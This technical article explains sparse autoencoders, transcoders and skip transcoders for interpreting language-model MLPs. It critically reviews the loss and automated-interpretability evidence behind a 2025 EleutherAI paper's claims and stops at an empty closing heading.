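# Skip transcoders and the claim that transcoders beat sparse autoencoders for interpretability

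## What are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and what was known before this paper?

A transcoder is a small neural network that imitates one layer of a language model in a form that people can inspect piece by piece. In January 2025, Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published "Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability". They claimed that a transcoder's hidden units are easier to explain than those of a sparse autoencoder, a better-established tool for the same purpose. They also claimed that skip transcoders, a variant that adds a linear map alongside the hidden units, have lower error and are no harder to interpret. These claims need different evidence because a transcoder could be easy to explain and still copy the layer poorly, or the reverse.

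Both tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs and which of its parts perform them.

### The MLP and its neurons

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to that vector twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions, and then a feedforward sublayer, the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), processes each position separately. If $x$ is the residual stream once attention has made its addition, the MLP's step is

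$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \mathrm{MLP}(x).$$

Some models, such as EleutherAI's Pythia models, which researchers often use for experiments of this sort, run attention and the MLP in parallel instead of one after the other. In either arrangement, sublayers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers.

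Inside the MLP, one matrix turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function acts on each number, and a second matrix turns the result back into a vector of the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated things rather than on one concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an extreme case from a one-layer model that Anthropic had altered so that very few neurons were active at once. One neuron was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy". Weak activation led the model to predict words like "was" or "said", and strong activation led it to predict "acy".

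*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes polysemanticity mostly to superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A neuron then takes part in many directions, so its activity alone is weak evidence of which concept is present.

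### Same shape, different target

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo superposition in a trained model. An SAE expands an activation vector into a much larger set of hidden units, keeps nearly all of them at zero on any token, and rebuilds the vector from the few that are nonzero. Researchers hope that each hidden unit, or latent, will correspond to a single concept, or feature. A transcoder has the same layers as an SAE and almost the same training loss. In the table, $v$ is any activation vector and $x$ is the input to an MLP.

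| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,v + b_{\text{enc}})$ | $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$ |
| Output | $\hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$ | $\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Loss | $\lVert v - \hat{v}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$ | $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$ |

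ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active the latent is, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the network scales by that activation and adds to the output. The squared error in the loss measures how far the output is from its target. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Later designs, including the 2025 paper's, often replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

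An SAE reconstructs a vector $v$ from itself, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$. Transcoders are usually compared with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, so that $v = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. Both networks then have the same target, but the SAE receives that target as its input, while the transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's computation. The transcoder's task therefore seems harder. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, the benefit is that a transcoder shows how a module transforms the information passing through it, whereas an SAE shows what a model represents at some point.

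### Why researchers wanted transcoders

Researchers had tried transcoders before the first thorough study of them. Li and colleagues did so in 2023 as a side experiment, found the results decent and went no further. In January 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described the idea in a short research note, which they asked readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. They had trained sparse networks to predict an MLP's output from the residual stream before it. The latents were interpretable, though the researchers could not yet say whether they were better or worse than an SAE's. They were sure, however, that such networks made it much easier to analyse circuits, which are sets of parts that together produce some behaviour.

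Two groups developed the idea in parallel in spring 2024. Ge and colleagues published in May, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda published *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* in June. The 2025 work builds most directly on the June paper. Its transcoder, the one shown in the table, is a single ReLU layer 32 times as wide as its input, trained with a squared-error loss and an L1 penalty.

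Dunefsky and colleagues explain their motive with an example about surnames. Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and wants to know what activates a certain latent in the later SAE. An experiment on one sentence shows that an earlier latent for Polish surnames matters. Would a latent for English surnames have done as well on some other sentence? Are there sentences where the Polish-surname latent is active and the later one is not? The single experiment leaves both questions open, and the MLP makes them hard to answer in general. An SAE latent usually corresponds to a dense mixture of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A standard estimate of the influence of an earlier activation $z$ on a later one $z'$ multiplies $z$ by a gradient that runs through the MLP's output $y$:

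$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor changes with every input, so the estimate applies only to the sentence it was computed for. Averaging over many sentences gives a general figure but loses the information about each one.

With transcoders in place of the MLPs, this difficulty goes away. An earlier transcoder adds to the residual stream a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation. A later latent takes the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. Since the residual stream is itself a sum, the dot product splits into one term for each earlier latent. The contribution of latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ at the same token position is therefore

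$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot e_j\bigr),$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of latent $j$. The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input. The dot product does not: it is a fact about the weights, settled once training ends. If the dot product is 0.5 and latent $i$ has an activation of 4 on some token, it contributes 2. On a token where latent $i$ is inactive it contributes nothing, but the 0.5 still describes the connection. For influence that passes between token positions, the attention score enters as a further factor that depends on the input.

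A fixed connection does not guarantee a fixed effect, because other latents can counteract it and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Ge and colleagues also derived that the connections are fixed, and named this property "edge invariance". They expect that if a main contributor to a later latent is active again on new text, the later latent will probably be active again too, unless latents with negative connections have also become active.

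Researchers can also use weights to find what a latent responds to before running the model on text. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a latent's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token's direct effect on the latent. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT2-small, an OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They concluded that the latent generally responds to Polish surnames. The pattern is fairly clear, though the label is slightly inexact because "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

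*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still traces circuits this way. It replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders and holds the attention patterns fixed, so that the direct effect of any latent on any later one is linear. It also adds back an error term, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. This makes the outputs match on the prompt under study, but it doesn't ensure that the transcoder's weights describe how the MLP computes its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* reports a warning from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict outputs accurately through a different mechanism from the original network's. One proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the derivatives of the two, so that they respond alike to small changes in the input as well as agreeing on the output. Without some such check,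 it remains a hypothesis that the transcoder's exact factorisation also describes the model.

### How transcoders compared with SAEs before 2025

Transcoders' easier circuit analysis would be of little use if their latents were worse than an SAE's, and one early test suggested that they were. The LessWrong post *sparse mlp distillation* reports training a wide, sparse copy of the second MLP in a two-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. About 29% of the copy's latents were near-duplicates of the original neurons, and no more interpretable than the originals. The copy's reconstruction error was at least 3.30, against 1.08 for an SAE on the same model, and the SAE's latents also scored best when the post's author graded the first 50 of each. However, the two networks had quite different training settings. A commenter who trained similar copies on a four-layer model found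 that a stronger L1 penalty removed most of the duplicates, and thought nearly all the latents still in use were interpretable.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran a more careful comparison, in which they rated interpretability blind. They drew 50 random latents from a transcoder at layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE at the same layer, then shuffled all 100 together. For each latent, they looked at the passages of web text on which it was most active and recorded whether they could see a pattern before checking which network the latent came from.

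| Rating | Transcoder | SAE on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples of 50, a gap of three would often arise by chance, and Dunefsky and colleagues concluded only that the two were about equally interpretable. The difference was larger in how many interpretable latents they judged to be "context-free", meaning active on a single token whatever the surrounding text. These made up 16 of the SAE's 38 interpretable latents but only 6 of the transcoder's 41. This might mean that transcoder latents capture more about context, but results from one layer of one model are weak evidence for that.

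The SAE in this rating was trained to reconstruct MLP inputs, not outputs. A footnote explains that the raters looked only at when a latent was active, which depends on its encoder vector. A transcoder's encoder vectors act on the MLP's input, so an SAE whose encoder also acts on that input is the closer match. The choice is sensible, but it means the blind rating is not direct evidence about the 2025 paper's first claim, which compares transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

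To compare accuracy, Dunefsky and colleagues did use SAEs trained on MLP outputs. They trained several networks of each kind with different values of $\lambda$, at layer 8 of GPT2-small and layer 15 of both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They then replaced the MLP's output with each network's output and measured how well the language model predicted 3.2 million tokens of web text. For the same average number of active latents, the transcoders' losses were as low as the SAEs' or lower on all three models. This is better than one might expect, since a transcoder has to compute the output that an SAE only has to copy. The differences are small in absolute terms because each test replaces a single MLP. For GPT2-small, the plotted losses range from about 3.60 to 3.68.

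Dunefsky and colleagues note that the SAEs in their comparison may have done worse than they could have, because to save computing power they used one learning rate for both kinds of network and chose it by a search on transcoders. Two months later, *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, gave some reason to take this concern seriously. It included a set of transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter model, trained almost identically to its SAEs. Contrary to the earlier result, these transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs trained on MLP outputs did at equal sparsity.

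The Gemma researchers did not know why. Transcoders might scale less well to larger models, or work less well with the gated MLPs that Gemma 2 has and GPT2-small lacks. The SAEs might have gained more from JumpReLU, an activation function that zeroes anything below a learned threshold, or from other training improvements that the earlier comparison had left out. The researchers also did not rule out a mistake in their own code or Dunefsky and colleagues' code. By late 2024, the evidence on loss was mixed across models, and the Gemma comparison had not tested interpretability.

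Dunefsky and colleagues had claimed only that transcoders perform "at least on par with SAEs" in sparsity, faithfulness to the model and interpretability to humans. "Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability" makes a stronger claim, which a tie in a blind rating of 100 latents could not have supported.

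## What does the skip connection add, and how much error does it remove?

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose's transcoders differ from earlier ones in two ways. Dunefsky and colleagues had used ReLU and an L1 penalty, where the 2025 design uses TopK. It also adds a linear path that runs from the input straight to the output. A skip transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

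The first term is the familiar sparse part in shorter notation. The encoder has weights $W_1$ and biases $b_1$, and $W_2$ holds the decoder vectors. The vector $b_2$ is a constant added to every output. The new term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, applies the same linear map to every token, whichever latents are active. In Pythia-160M, $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a 768 by 768 matrix. Without the skip term, the formula describes a plain transcoder.

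### The rank limit

The argument for the extra matrix concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix's output can vary. Take a change to $x$ that is small enough to leave the same $k$ latents active. A plain transcoder's output then changes linearly, through the matrix

$$\sum_{i \in A} d_i\, e_i^{\top},$$

where $A$ is the set of active latents, and $d_i$ and $e_i$ are the decoder and encoder vectors of latent $i$. Each latent responds to one input direction and writes along one output direction, so the rank of the sum is at most $k$. With $k = 32$ and an input of 768 dimensions, there are at least 736 independent directions in which a small change to the input has no effect on the output.

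The MLP is much less constrained. A ReLU MLP divides its input space into polytopes (regions with flat sides) and applies a different linear map, plus a constant, in each. Many neurons are active at once, so these maps have relatively high rank. Paulo and colleagues note that a modified version of this description applies to other activation functions. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe the same limit on transcoders in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They think it likely explains why a higher-rank design matches the original MLP's response to small input changes better than transcoders do.

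With the skip connection, the local matrix becomes $W_{\text{skip}} + \sum_{i \in A} d_i e_i^{\top}$, which can have full rank. But $W_{\text{skip}}$ is the same for every input, so the difference between the local matrices at any two inputs still has rank at most $2k$. The skip can therefore capture linear behaviour that the MLP shows on all inputs, but the latents still have to capture whatever changes between inputs.

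A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Suppose an MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_1, x_2) = \bigl(3x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1),\; 3x_2\bigr).$$

At $x = (2, 3)$, the output is $(8, 9)$. A skip map that multiplies the input by 3 gives $(6, 9)$, and one latent with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1) = 2$ and decoder vector $(1, 0)$ adds the remaining $(2, 0)$. Together, the skip map and this latent reproduce the output exactly for every other input as well, and no latent is active when $x_2$ is below 1.

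Without the skip, the obvious solution has three latents active at $(2, 3)$: one for $3x_1$, one for $3x_2$ and one for the bend at $x_2 = 1$. Two ReLU latents could match the MLP on one side of the bend, where it is linear. But matching it exactly on both sides requires a third that switches on at the bend, so three are active at some inputs. In a real model, a plain transcoder may use many of its $k$ active latents on linear behaviour of this kind.

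### What the skip costs

The skip matrix adds few parameters. In Pythia-160M it has $768^2$ weights, or about 0.59 million. A transcoder with 32,768 latents already has about 50 million in its encoder and decoder, so the skip makes it about 1.2% larger. The proportion is similar in bigger models. For Llama 3.2 3B, *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) lists 604 million parameters without the skip and 614 million with it.

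There is also a cost in legibility, because $W_{\text{skip}}$ is dense. Whatever passes through it bypasses the latents, so nobody can label it by looking at where a latent is active. The skip does at least preserve the fixed connections that made transcoders attractive for circuit analysis. If a skip transcoder lies between an earlier latent $i$ and a later latent $j$, the contribution that travels through its skip path is

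$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(e_j^{\top} W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i\bigr).$$

As with a direct connection, only the activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input.

### Training and conversion to the residual stream

At the start of training, $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_2$ is the mean MLP output, so the network predicts the same vector for every token and explains none of the variance. SAEs usually start with the decoder set to the transpose of the encoder. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, explain that this transpose initialization makes sense only for a network that has to approximate the identity function, which a transcoder does not have to do.

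The training loss is the squared error $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - f(x)\rVert_2^2$. It needs no sparsity penalty because TopK fixes how many latents are active. Paulo and colleagues set $k$ to 32, 64 or 128 and trained on 8 billion tokens.

The skip also makes it possible to turn a finished transcoder into one for the residual stream. The stream after the MLP is $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, and adding the identity matrix $I$ to $W_{\text{skip}}$ gives

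$$x + f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2.$$

The result predicts the updated stream with the same latents and no further training. A plain transcoder has no skip matrix to which the identity could be added, so its few active latents would have to copy all 768 dimensions of the stream. The equation assumes that $x$ is the residual stream itself. Many transformers normalise the stream before the MLP, and a transcoder trained on the normalised vector would need the original stream added back separately.

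### Loss with and without the skip

Paulo and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss increase, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's or transcoder's output replaces the MLP's. Lower is better. On Pythia-160M they found:

| | SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 32$ | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| $k = 64$ | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |

The skip connection removes 41% of the plain transcoder's loss increase at $k = 32$ and 60% at $k = 64$, which is a large gain for about 1% more weights. The skip transcoder's loss increase is also lower than the SAE's, by 34% at $k = 32$ and 25% at $k = 64$.

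The plain transcoder was less accurate than the SAE at both settings. It may still be more interpretable, as the paper's title claims, but on these figures only the version with a skip connection could beat the SAE on both measures. Quirke and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2025 paper, later wrote that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this.

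The plain transcoder's loss increase rose from 1.23 to 1.46 when $k$ doubled from 32 to 64, although more active latents should allow a closer fit. Training may have gone badly in the $k = 64$ run, or the squared error may have fallen while the loss rose, since the two don't always move together. Either way, the 60% improvement at $k = 64$ probably overstates what a skip connection usually contributes, and the result at $k = 32$ is the safer estimate.

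On the other models, the skip transcoder again had a lower loss increase than the SAE, by very different margins:

| | SAE | Skip transcoder | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.49 | 0.43 | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60 | 0.53 | 67% |

The Gemma result shows the largest advantage for skip transcoders, but it is also the easiest to doubt. According to the paper's appendix, the Gemma SAEs explain only 16.5 to 21.6% of the variance in the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explain 67 to 82%. The SAEs receive that output as their input, so they most likely explain so little of it because they were trained poorly. Well-trained SAEs might have explained much more. *Gemma Scope* reported the opposite ranking on the same language model, though its transcoders had no skip connection. The Pythia and Llama comparisons are better evidence that skip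 transcoders have lower loss than SAEs, and they suggest a smaller advantage.

Variance explained is also a weaker measure than loss, because a network can capture variation that hardly affects the model's predictions. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear map to correct the output. Adding a skip connection from the layer's input raised the variance explained but did not bring the model's predictions any closer to the original's. In the 2025 experiments on Pythia-160M, however, the skip clearly lowered the loss.

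### Do plain transcoders always do worse?

Plain transcoders don't always lose to SAEs, though the rank argument might seem to imply that they would. Dunefsky and colleagues' plain transcoders matched or beat SAEs on three language models, and Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, got a similar result on FLUX.1 schnell, a model that generates images from text.

FLUX builds an image over several denoising steps and processes image and text tokens in separate streams, each with its own MLPs. Mazur and colleagues compared SAEs and transcoders at three depths in each stream, training three networks of each kind for each of the six configurations. Both kinds had the same architecture and training set-up, with ReLU, an L1 penalty and an encoder input adjusted according to the denoising step. Neither kind had a skip connection. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' error was comparable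 to the SAEs' or modestly lower in all six configurations. This was squared error on the MLP's output, so the result is not directly comparable with the loss figures from Pythia.

In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a plain transcoder beat an SAE by much more. The experiment used a language model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its decoder vectors were closer to the true ones. This fits the rank argument well, because when only a few neurons are active, the MLP's local map has low rank. A plain transcoder therefore loses little by also being limited to low rank, whereas an ordinary MLP is harder for it to approximate.

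Low rank cannot explain the FLUX result or Dunefsky and colleagues' result, since those MLPs were ordinary. The activation function may matter. With an L1 penalty, a transcoder can use many latents on a difficult token and few on an easy one, whereas TopK allows the same number on every token. The rank limit might therefore hurt a TopK transcoder more. No experiment described here isolates that effect, and differences in models and tuning could equally be responsible. The Pythia-160M figures show only that, in that set-up, plain transcoders were less accurate than SAEs and the skip connection more than made up the difference.

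### How much error a single fixed map leaves

If rank is the obstacle, a design that gives each active unit a higher-rank map should do better still. Oldfield and colleagues tested such a design, the Mixture of Decoders, against plain and skip transcoders on GPT-2, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B. Their network computes a dense hidden layer $h$ of the same width as the original MLP's and then chooses $K$ units to transform it:

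$$\hat{y} = \sum_{n \in A} a_n\, W_n^{\top} h, \qquad W_n = D\,\mathrm{diag}(c_n).$$

Here $a_n$ is the activation of unit $n$. All units share the matrix $D$, and each has its own vector $c_n$ that rescales the columns of $D$. If $c_n$ contains no zeros, $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$, so a single active unit can apply a full-rank map. Sharing $D$ keeps the parameter count close to a plain transcoder's.

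The Mixture of Decoders had a lower loss than the skip transcoders at every level of sparsity, despite having fewer parameters. Oldfield and colleagues found that their networks tended to learn one shared unit that performs a common base transformation, a role they compare to that of the skip connection. The other active units can then specialise in what is particular to a token. A skip transcoder also has a common transformation, but each of its other units is still a single vector.

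At Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues tried a related design in which each active unit applies a linear map of rank 32 to 512. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, their smallest networks had lower error at equal sparsity than plain transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. They describe the work as preliminary.

Both results match what the rank argument predicts, and they suggest that one fixed matrix recovers only part of what the latents miss. But Oldfield and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because their dense hidden layer also has the MLP's kind of nonlinearity. In their tests, versions with GELU or gated units were much more accurate than versions with ReLU. They also trained every network on 480 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in the 2025 paper, and longer training might help some designs more than others.

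### What the skip matrix might contain

Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of $W_{\text{skip}}$ to future work. An obvious guess is that it learns the best linear approximation of the MLP. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, supply a way to check. Among all maps of the form $Bx + a$, the one with the smallest squared error has

$$B = \mathrm{Cov}[\mathrm{MLP}(x), x]\;\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1}.$$

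This is ordinary least-squares regression. Belrose and Rigg showed how to calculate the covariances directly from an MLP's weights if its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a Gaussian mixture, so the approximation needs no training.

A trained $W_{\text{skip}}$ need not equal $B$, because the latents can capture some of the linear behaviour as well. If $z$ is the vector of latent activations after TopK, the skip matrix that minimises the squared error for those latents is

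$$W_{\text{skip}} = B - W_2\,\mathrm{Cov}[z, x]\;\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1}.$$

The second term is the part of the latents' output linearly predictable from $x$. A small difference between $W_{\text{skip}}$ and $B$ would mean that the skip captures nearly all the linear behaviour. Researchers could then calculate the skip in advance and train the latents on the remainder. A large difference would mean that many latents still carry linear behaviour, as in the toy example without a skip.

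No one appears to have published a comparison of the two matrices. Belrose and Rigg tested their method only on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and suggested transformers as a next step. In that network, the linear approximation got sharply worse partway through training, while a quadratic one still explained over 95% of the variance at the end of training. The MLPs of a language model may behave differently, so researchers would have to measure how much of each MLP's output a linear map can capture.

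## Are transcoder features easier to interpret than SAE features?

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) used automated interpretability scores to test the claim in their title, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. The claim needs a separate test because a low loss is not evidence that people can understand a network's latents. A language model writes an explanation of a latent, and the score depends on how well that explanation predicts where the latent is active. Even the smallest networks in the paper have 32,768 latents, too many for people to rate by hand.

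### How a latent gets its score

Two of the same researchers had helped develop the method a few months earlier. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail, and the 2025 paper follows it closely.

The researchers run the language model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. They sort those places by activation strength, divide them into ten groups and take four from each. This gives 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, reads the passages and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. The same model then applies the explanation to 50 passages where the latent is active, five from each group, and 50 where it is not.

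Suppose a latent is active on words about borrowing money, and its explanation is "words related to loans". There are three ways to test this explanation.

- Detection asks about whole passages. The model should answer yes to "She repaid the loan in March" and no to "The river froze in March". It doesn't have to know which word activates the latent.
- Fuzzing asks about particular words. Each passage has some words marked, and the model judges whether the marks fit the explanation. A mark on "loan" is correct and a mark on "March" is not.
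- Simulation asks for a number at every token. If the true activations are 3 on "repaid" and 8 on "loan", a model that predicts 4 and 9 there, and zero elsewhere, does very well. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Detection and fuzzing scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives about 50%. In the 2024 experiments, explanations assigned to latents at random scored 51% on both tests. An SAE with random weights scored 54 to 55%, and SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B scored 70 to 76%.

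The tests can disagree about the same explanation. For one Gemma latent, the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. It described the right kind of word but was too vague about the contexts. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted the text. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the automated scores follow human judgement only moderately well.

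### The scores in the 2025 paper

Skip transcoders scored higher than SAEs trained on MLP outputs in all four language models. These are the results at $k = 32$, in per cent:

| | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 |
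| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 |

Simulation gave the same ranking, with scores of 0.47 against 0.28 on Pythia-160M and 0.44 against 0.35 on Gemma. It takes much more compute, so those averages come from 50 latents per network, compared with 500 for fuzzing and detection.

Most of this advantage comes from replacing the SAE with a transcoder of any kind, and the skip connection adds little. On Pythia-160M, a plain transcoder scored 85.4% on fuzzing, 10.8 points above the SAE and 1.0 point below the skip transcoder. At $k = 64$, the SAE scored 71.8%, the plain transcoder 83.7% and the skip transcoder 86.9%. The paper gives plain transcoder scores only for Pythia-160M, so readers have to assume that the skip connection also makes little difference on other models.

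The gap shrinks from about 11 points on the Pythia models to about 4 on Gemma. The Gemma SAEs have the highest scores of any SAEs in the table, although they explain less than 22% of the variance in the MLP's output. Evidently, an SAE's latents can be easy to explain even when the SAE reconstructs that output poorly.

The table in the paper has no error bars, but they can be roughly estimated from the 2024 experiments. The middle half of one SAE's fuzzing scores in those experiments ran from 67 to 86%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 14 points. With 500 latents from each network, the difference between two averages would then have a standard error of about 0.9 points. Chance in sampling the latents could easily produce the 1-point gap between plain and skip transcoders at $k = 32$, but not the 4-point gap on Gemma.

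This estimate leaves out variation between training runs and variation from the scoring method. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured the variation from scoring on SAEs for Pythia-160M and an 8-billion-parameter model. They changed the text source, the sample of example passages, the model that wrote explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice between three SAE designs. They found fuzzing unreliable for individual latents under every change, and advise against relying on it alone.

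Their results do less to undermine a comparison of averages within one paper. Average detection scores on Pythia-160M stayed between 65.5 and 68.8% across four very different text sources, even as the ranking of individual latents changed. Paulo and colleagues also scored every network the same way, using 40 passages per explanation, while van der Ben and colleagues used at most 10. All three tests by Paulo and colleagues favour transcoders. Chance in the scoring is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 to 12 points, though repeating the comparison with several training runs would make the smaller Gemma result more convincing.

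### Where the latents are weakly active

Many SAE latents make sense only where they are strongly active. A latent might respond strongly to loans and weakly to various unrelated words, and an explanation based on the strongest examples would miss the weak responses. The tests draw passages from all ten activation groups, so the researchers could check how well each explanation fit as activations got weaker.

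Accuracy fell for every kind of network, but more slowly for plain and skip transcoders than for SAEs. Explanations of transcoder latents also produced fewer false positives, and their scores varied less. Paulo and colleagues conclude that transcoder latents probably represent a single concept over more of their range. This result is more informative than the averages because it addresses a specific weakness of SAEs.

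Transcoders also have this problem. Quirke and colleagues describe a skip-transcoder latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model, that is active inside the documentation of Python code in its top seven activation groups but in all sorts of text unrelated to code in the lower groups.

### Sparse probing and feature absorption

The 2025 paper also lists "improved quality" on two other tests among its contributions, but its appendix supports this claim less strongly than it supports the interpretability scores.

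Sparse probing tests whether a few latents contain enough information to classify text, for example by sentiment or language, by measuring the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on only those latents. Skip transcoders beat SAEs at five of six layers in Pythia-160M and four of seven in Llama, but lost at all three Gemma layers for which the paper gives both figures. The margins were mostly under five points. The paper describes performance in its main text as "similar", with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers, but that advantage does not appear on Gemma.

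Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on an input it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because another latent represents that word and already implies its first letter. Someone who trusted the label "starts with L" would wrongly expect the first latent to activate on "lion", and such exceptions are hard to foresee.

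SAEs had lower (better) absorption scores than skip transcoders at 11 of the 18 layers tested across three models. The scores vary widely. In Llama's first layer, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, while in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Many of the stated uncertainties are around 20 points. Paulo and colleagues call the results noisy and write that transcoders can show absorption "just as much as SAEs". They had no strong reason to expect otherwise, since a transcoder changes what the network has to predict but keeps the sparse training that seems to cause absorption.

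### Does the encoder's position explain the gap?

Replacing an SAE with a transcoder changes both the network's task and its encoder's input, which becomes the MLP's input instead of its output. All three interpretability tests depend only on when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. If concepts are easier to read off an MLP's input than its output, a transcoder would score higher even if learning the MLP's computation didn't make its latents easier to interpret.

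Some evidence suggests that position matters. In the 2024 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs on the residual stream had a median fuzzing score of 81%, compared with 79% for SAEs on MLP outputs. For detection, the scores were 83% and 79%. An MLP reads from the residual stream, so these differences may indicate how much a transcoder gains from its encoder's position alone. The fuzzing difference is about a quarter of the gap that the 2025 paper reports for Llama 3.2 1B, and the detection difference is about half. The models and SAEs differ, so these fractions are rough, but they suggest that position explains only part of the gap.

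The 2025 paper doesn't include the obvious control, an SAE trained on MLP inputs and scored in the same way. Dunefsky and colleagues did compare transcoders with MLP-input SAEs in a small blind rating, and found no clear difference.

The objection matters little to someone choosing between a transcoder and an SAE on MLP outputs, who can rely on the transcoder's higher scores whatever causes them. An SAE on MLP inputs could not replace the transcoder, because its decoder reconstructs the input and doesn't show what the MLP adds. But the objection does weaken the broader idea that learning a computation produces clearer latents than learning a representation. It also limits the support for the paper's advice to consider transcoders instead of residual-stream SAEs. That advice rests mainly on evidence that these SAEs learn very similar latents at nearby layers, and the paper gives no interpretability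 scores for them.

### Could high scores come from simple latents?

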